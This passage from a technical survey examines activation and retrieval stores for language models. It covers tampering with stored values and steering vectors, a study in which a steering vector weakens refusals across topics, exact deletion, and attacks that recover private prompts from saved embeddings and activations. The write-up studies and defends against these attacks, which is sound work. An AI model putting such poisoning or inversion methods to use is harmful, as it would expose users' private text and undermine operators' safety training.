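An attacker who can edit stored values does not need to influence the search. The keys still match the right inputs, so checking them does not reveal the edit. The attacker needs more access than someone who can only send questions, either permission to write to the store's files or a way to supply a vector that the operator saves. Changing a label in K-CAST or a next word in kNN-LM counts as one bad entry under the limits on votes and mixtures. Changing a steering vector can have a larger effect because the vector acts on the model's internal state.

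Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested vectors from models fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, writing insecure code. Each vector was the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompts. Adding it to the original model made that model comply with harmful requests unrelated to code. The table shows how often the responses to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, were both harmful and coherent.

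| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In all four models, the vector did more harm than the fine-tuning it came from. The fine-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma were no more harmful on this test than the originals, so an operator who tested only the fine-tuned models would have missed the danger.

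Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase, which suggests that the harm came from the vector's direction and not simply from disturbing the model. However, vectors can also cause harm that nobody intended. Cao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random vectors weakened refusals and vectors meant to enforce a format such as JSON made attacks on the model's safety training more successful.

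Both of Cao and colleagues' main tests consist of harmful requests, so the results are good evidence that one vector can weaken refusals across many topics, but weaker evidence that it makes a model misbehave when nobody asks it to.

Limiting the length of such vectors might help, although Cao and colleagues did not test this as a defence. In a separate experiment on Qwen 3.5 27B, they varied the steering strength. The share of responses that were both harmful and coherent was 0.3% at strength 1 and 37.4% at strength 2.5, but fell to zero at strength 5 because the model was producing nonsense. A cap near strength 1 would have prevented almost all of the harm in this case, but it might also have disabled legitimate vectors that need more strength to work.

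Averaging could have a similar effect. If a system with k = 8 averaged this vector at strength 2.5 with seven harmless ones, the vector's contribution would fall to about 0.3. This assumes that the other vectors don't push in the same direction and that the system doesn't scale the average back up. K-CAST would not be protected in this way, because its neighbours choose only the sign of a single steering vector. Altering that vector would affect every input, however many neighbours voted.

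### How far the evidence applies to activation stores

Direct attacks on kNN-LM stores or on libraries of steering vectors are hard to find in published research. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) attacks kNN-LM stores to extract private text, not to change the model's output. Cao and colleagues mention that a system could keep steering vectors in a database and retrieve them for different requests, but they added their vectors directly and did not build such a store.

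Some features of the tested attacks should carry over to activation stores, which also rank entries by distance between learned vectors, and where a few close entries can outweigh millions of distant ones. A system that relies on a single key within a threshold, as GRACE does, shares the semantic cache's basic weakness. An attacker who knows the model's weights can compute its activations for any text, and so can work out the keys as Zhong and colleagues' attacker could. This applies to all models with downloadable weights, including most of those in this research.

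The success rates are less likely to carry over. Search encoders are trained to give matching texts similar vectors, whereas activations at a given layer also reflect wording, position and the next word. kNN-LM searches again for every token, so one planted entry affects only the contexts near it, and the interpolation weight λ limits its effect there. An attacker who can submit only text cannot freely choose a key or a steering vector, because the model computes both.

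Who can write to the store may matter more than any of these differences. GRACE's entries come from an operator who has noticed a mistake, so an attacker would have to get a false correction approved. Goodtriever's entries come from public comments, which anyone can post, although human annotators label them. Jumle's memory saves what users say, so it is the most exposed of the three if users share it.

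## Studies of inspection, deletion and privacy

When a system with a store misbehaves, the operator needs to find the entry responsible, work out what it did and remove it. The system can always list the entries it retrieved. Understanding and removing them is easy in some systems and hard in others. Keeping entries for people to inspect also creates a privacy risk, because saved activations can reveal the text they came from.

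### Crediting an output to entries

With next-word lookup, an operator can calculate exactly how much each retrieved entry contributed to a word's probability, because the interpolation formula that Khandelwal and colleagues use is a sum. It has one term for the model and one for each retrieved entry that stores that word.

In the earlier example with three neighbours and λ = 0.25, word A had a final probability of 0.335. The model supplied 0.150 of this, the entry at squared distance 1 supplied 0.176, and the one at squared distance 4 supplied 0.009. In the rugby example, the store supplied about 0.25 of the final probability of 0.34 for "development", almost all of it from one passage.

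An entry's share can differ from the change in probability that deleting it would cause. If the operator deleted the entry at squared distance 1 and the next entry was too far away to matter, the two remaining neighbours would take over its weight. The probability of A would fall by 0.155, slightly less than the entry's share. Duplicates make the difference much larger. If two identical passages each supply half of a word's weight, deleting one changes almost nothing, because the other takes over its weight.

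Goodtriever's predictions cannot be split into a sum of contributions from individual stored examples, because it divides one store's prediction by the other's and then rescales the result. K-CAST's predictions can be split only partly, because an operator can count each neighbour's vote but cannot measure how much the resulting steering changed the answer.

When a system adds or replaces a vector in a middle layer, the operator knows which entry supplied the vector but not how it affected the output, because every later layer transforms it. The operator can measure the total effect by running the model with and without the vector. If the system averaged several vectors, the operator can measure the effect of each by leaving them out one at a time, but these effects may not add up to the total.

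Jumle found stored vectors that had the opposite effect to the preferences they were meant to represent. A log would have recorded that a question about music retrieved the statement "I can't stand jazz music", which looks correct, but the stored vector was pushing the model to recommend jazz. An operator therefore has to test what each vector does as well as record when the system uses it.

### Do neighbour lists help people?

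In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) used stored activations to find faults in models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One example described a man in a white and orange shirt jumping into the air. BERT wrongly labelled the statement that his feet were not touching the ground as a contradiction. The four nearest training examples were all contradictions that mentioned colours. This suggested that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction, and a separate test of which words influenced its answer supported this.

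Neighbours also helped to find wrong labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of 1,666 training examples. They flagged the nearest neighbour of a new example whenever the neighbour's label differed from BERT's prediction. This found 73% of the wrong labels, and 84% of the flagged examples were mislabelled. To find as many by checking the examples with the highest training error first, they would have had to go through about 65% of the data.

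In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people with no background in the subject to judge whether a model had correctly identified handwritten numbers in Kannada, an Indian script. With each image, participants saw three training examples of the number the model had predicted. One group saw the image's nearest neighbours, and the other saw examples more typical of that number.

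| Model's answer | Rated correctness with nearest neighbours (1 to 5) | Rated correctness with typical examples (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Wrong | 2.83 | 2.49 |

Typical examples exposed the errors better than nearest neighbours did, probably because the nearest neighbours resemble the misread image and make the mistake look reasonable. The study had no group without examples, so it does not show how much either kind helped. *AIDE* (2024) tested another way of choosing examples, with 33 people, and also had no control group. An auditor could also look at typical examples, but the system did not use them, so they cannot replace the nearest neighbours in an audit.

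Long lists of neighbours are also hard to inspect. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that people cannot work through a nearest-neighbour prediction themselves when k is very high. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) adds that in high-dimensional data even individual neighbours may be too complex to interpret. With 1,024 neighbours per token, kNN-LM retrieves more than 200,000 neighbours for a 200-token reply. Sorting them by weight helps when a few dominate, as in the rugby example, but not at Goodtriever's high temperature, which makes the weights nearly equal.

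Neighbours can also mislead people about causes when they are used only to explain a trained model. Rajani and colleagues found, however, that the retrieved examples did matter as a group. When they removed the 10% of training examples that their searches retrieved most often and retrained BERT, performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing random examples.

The link is weaker for individual predictions. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) removed the nearest neighbours of each test image from the training set and retrained the model. This changed at most 1% of predictions for handwritten digits and 19% to 23% for small colour photographs. Removing 20 neighbours changed no more predictions than removing one. For the photographs, the model's error on the test image usually fell. They did not retrain on the full data for comparison,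 so many of the changes may come from retraining itself.

This problem does not arise when the decision comes directly from the store. K-CAST takes a vote among the nearest stored activations, so deleting enough of them changes the result.

### When deletion is exact

Deletion is exact if it leaves the system as if the entry had never been added. Deletion from kNN-LM is exact when the system searches every key directly, because each entry consists only of its own key and next word. Deletion is less complete when entries share something.

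The simplest shared component is an average. K-CAST's entries vote separately, but its steering vector comes from averages over the training arguments, so an argument deleted from the vote still has a small influence on the steering. The operator can correct an average of n vectors without recomputing it from the start:

new average = (n × old average − deleted vector) ÷ (n − 1)

The correction requires the deleted vector, so the operator has to make it before discarding the vector. CAST and DSEM use the main direction of variation, which cannot be corrected this way, so the operator has to recompute it from the remaining examples.

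GRACE's entries affect one another through their radii. In the earlier example, adding key B at 1.2 reduced key A's radius from 1 to 0.6. If the operator then deletes B, A's radius stays at 0.6, and the rewording at −0.8 still gets the model's original wrong answer. GRACE may also have handled a correction by widening an existing key's radius, which leaves no separate entry to delete. To undo either change, the operator would need a record of the edits and would replay them without the unwanted one.

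A jointly fitted matrix mixes entries more thoroughly. Suppose that Jumle's matrix holds one pair, with key k₁ and shift s₁, and that a second key k₂ has a cosine of 0.3 with the first. The matrix already returns 0.3s₁ for k₂, so the update rule writes only the difference:

M = s₁k₁ᵀ + (s₂ − 0.3s₁)k₂ᵀ

If the operator deletes the first pair by subtracting s₁k₁ᵀ, the matrix returns s₂ − 0.3s₁ for the second key, so 30% of the deleted shift remains, in the opposite direction. To store several memories in one matrix, Jumle uses a least-squares fit, which does not depend on the order in which they are written. The operator can delete a pair exactly by refitting the matrix to the other pairs, if the system has kept them. Giving each memory its own matrix, as Jumle did in the experiments, avoids this interference between memories.

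A deleted entry can also leave smaller traces in processing that the keys share. Rajani and colleagues normalise every key using the mean and spread of the whole dataset, so an exact deletion would move all the other keys slightly. Jumle avoids this by estimating the whitening from generic prompts. Khandelwal and colleagues' search index groups keys around 4,096 cluster centres, which they fitted to one million randomly chosen keys. An entry in their store of 103 million had about a 1% chance of being in that sample. If it was, deleting it does not remove its influence on the centres.

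Traces this small rarely affect the output. They matter more when the group is small, since each of ten examples contributes a tenth of the average, or when the operator has promised to remove all influence of someone's data.

### SILO: keeping removable text out of the weights

Even exact deletion from a store does not remove what the model learned in training. Khandelwal and colleagues often filled the store with the model's own training text, so a deleted passage could still influence predictions through the weights.

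In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put copyrighted or private text in a separate kNN-LM store. If a copyright owner objects, the operator can delete the owner's text from the store without retraining the model.

On eight kinds of text that the training data covered poorly, such as news, emails and product reviews, the store lowered average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text with legal restrictions, scored 11.3, so the store closed about 91% of the gap. Retrieving text and adding it to the prompt lowered perplexity only to 16.9.

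To test removal, Min and colleagues measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter books, using stores that never contained the book being tested. The table gives the averages.

| System | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| SILO without a store | 17.4 |
| SILO, store with no Harry Potter books | 16.5 |
| SILO, store with the other six books | 12.9 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

Leaving out the six books eliminated 80% of the store's benefit, and the rest came from other books. This is good evidence that removal greatly reduces what a series contributes to predictions, but Min and colleagues did not test whether the system could still quote the removed books. Reviews or other books in a store may quote the same passages, and those copies would remain after the originals were deleted.

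Min and colleagues also give examples of attribution. In one, a passage from the sixth Harry Potter book described a mass breakout from "Azkaban", and the top match was a sentence in the fourth book about someone sent to the same prison. The examples were selected, so they show that an operator can trace a prediction to a passage, but not how often the passage gives a useful explanation. They acknowledge that the system can still copy text from its store, and that the design reduces legal risk without eliminating it.

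### What users can extract

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) suggested keeping private data out of a model's weights and supplying it through a retrieval database. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* tested whether this protects the data, using GPT-2 and about 500,000 emails from Enron, a company whose internal email became public.

The attacker can only ask the system to complete text and to report the perplexity of a passage. The attacker generates many completions, ranks them by how likely they are to be memorised, and keeps the highest-ranked. The study counted the real phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses in the top 1,000 completions, and how many of the top 5,000 closely resembled a private email.

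| System | Perplexity on emails | Identifiers extracted | Resembling a private email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with a store of emails | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with a store of emails | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

A store of private emails leaked somewhat more identifiers than fine-tuning did, but slightly fewer whole passages. Using both leaked the most. Keeping private data in the store makes it easier to delete but does not keep it secret. Raising λ, which gives the store more influence, leaked more identifiers, while retrieving more neighbours leaked fewer because each one counted for less.

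Cleaning the data worked well for information that a program can recognise. Replacing every identifier with a random public one, in both the store and the fine-tuning text, reduced the number extracted from 54 to zero and raised perplexity only from 16.12 to 16.38. When the store was cleaned but the model making the predictions had trained on the original emails, between 16 and 23 identifiers still leaked. An operator therefore has to consider the model's weights as well as the store's entries.

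Whole passages were harder to protect. One defence combined a public store with keys from the fine-tuned model and queries from the public model, and reduced the number of recovered passages to 54. But its perplexity was 31.57, and the public model alone was more accurate and more private.

### Recovering text from saved vectors

Someone who obtains the store itself has more information than someone who can only send prompts. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied this threat using text embeddings, which search systems use to represent whole passages. Their attacker has a stolen embedding and can run the embedding model on any text. A trained network generates a guess at the passage from the stolen embedding, the attacker computes the embedding of the guess, and a second network uses the difference between the two embeddings to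 correct the guess.

After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates kept at each step, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It did worse on longer text. With an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 61% of 32-token passages but only 8% of passages that averaged 81 tokens. An attacker may not need every word, though. From clinical notes with invented patient names, the method recovered only 26% of complete notes but 89% of full names.

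Newer embedding models are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with only five rounds of correction. It recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalisation. They recommend considering access controls for stored embeddings.

Language model activations can reveal even more about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at their last token. The probability of such a collision is zero when the weights start at random values, and ordinary training keeps it at zero. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. *Language Model Memory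 and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only for inputs made of real tokens, but those are the inputs that matter for privacy.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. The attacker needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. Starting with the first position, SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one makes the model reproduce the saved activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker doesn't have to search over whole prompts.

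SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 small, taking 28 seconds on average. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, taking about nine minutes on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most failures involved common function words, and the search recovered words that carried meaning almost perfectly.

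How much a stolen store reveals depends on what it contains. An attacker can read text directly from a kNN-LM store, because its values are the next words, which give the text when read in their original order. Shuffling the entries would not protect the text much, because an attacker who knew how a document began could compute the matching key, look up the next word, add it to the text and repeat.

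GRACE and K-CAST save one activation per prompt. In principle, that activation identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a network trained to reconstruct a prompt's meaning from a single activation. Jumle and HoReN average activations over tokens, which Nikolaou and colleagues' proof does not cover. Averaging may not offer much protection, however, because Morris and colleagues recovered text from embeddings that also represent a whole passage with one vector.

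An attacker who already suspects what a user said can run the suspected sentence through the model and check whether the resulting activation matches a saved one. This works even if nobody can reconstruct the sentence from the saved activation alone.

Adding random noise to embeddings can make it harder to recover the original text. When Morris and colleagues added a small amount to each embedding, their reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value and search quality fell by about 2%. They did not test an attacker who had trained on noisy embeddings. Noise would be riskier in a system like GRACE, where a small shift can move a query outside a key's radius.

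Saved activations therefore need the same protection as the text they came from, including limits on who can read them and how long the operator keeps them. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection duties should apply equally to both. Deleting a user's messages while keeping the activations saved from them does not fully delete the messages. Keeping the source text beside each entry makes the entry much easier to inspect, and may add little risk if an attacker could recover the text anyway.

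### Systems in use and audit records

All these results come from research experiments. None of the studies describes a commercial product that searches activations by similarity, so they do not show how quickly operators correct or delete entries in practice, or how often incidents occur.

Commercial providers do offer prompt caching, in which they save the attention keys and values for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them only when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. A merely similar prompt therefore cannot retrieve the wrong entry. The cache still holds internal states, and Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as one way an attacker could get the data that SIPIT needs.

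An operator who runs a store of activations would need records of both the entries and their use:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Source text, author and date | Shows what an entry contains and helps people find their own data |
| Model version, layer and token position | Lets the operator detect outdated keys and rebuild them |
| Value and how the system computed it, including any reference text it subtracted | Helps explain errors such as reversed preferences |
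| Averages, whitening and index that include the entry | Shows what to recompute after a deletion |
| Each retrieval, with its distance, weight and gate decision | Shows which entries acted and how closely they matched |
| Outputs with and without the entry, for a sample of prompts | Shows what the entry does |
| Changes and deletions, with the person responsible | Lets the operator replay edits and confirm removals |

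These records are small for a system such as GRACE, which uses at most one entry at a time. kNN-LM would need about 4 megabytes to record every neighbour for a 500-token reply, at eight bytes per neighbour. Recording only the ten entries with the most weight for each token would reduce this to about 40 kilobytes.

The records are private data because they link people's prompts to stored text. When the operator deletes an entry, they must also delete its source text and test outputs. The log can keep the entry's number and the date of deletion, which is enough to show that later replies did not use it.
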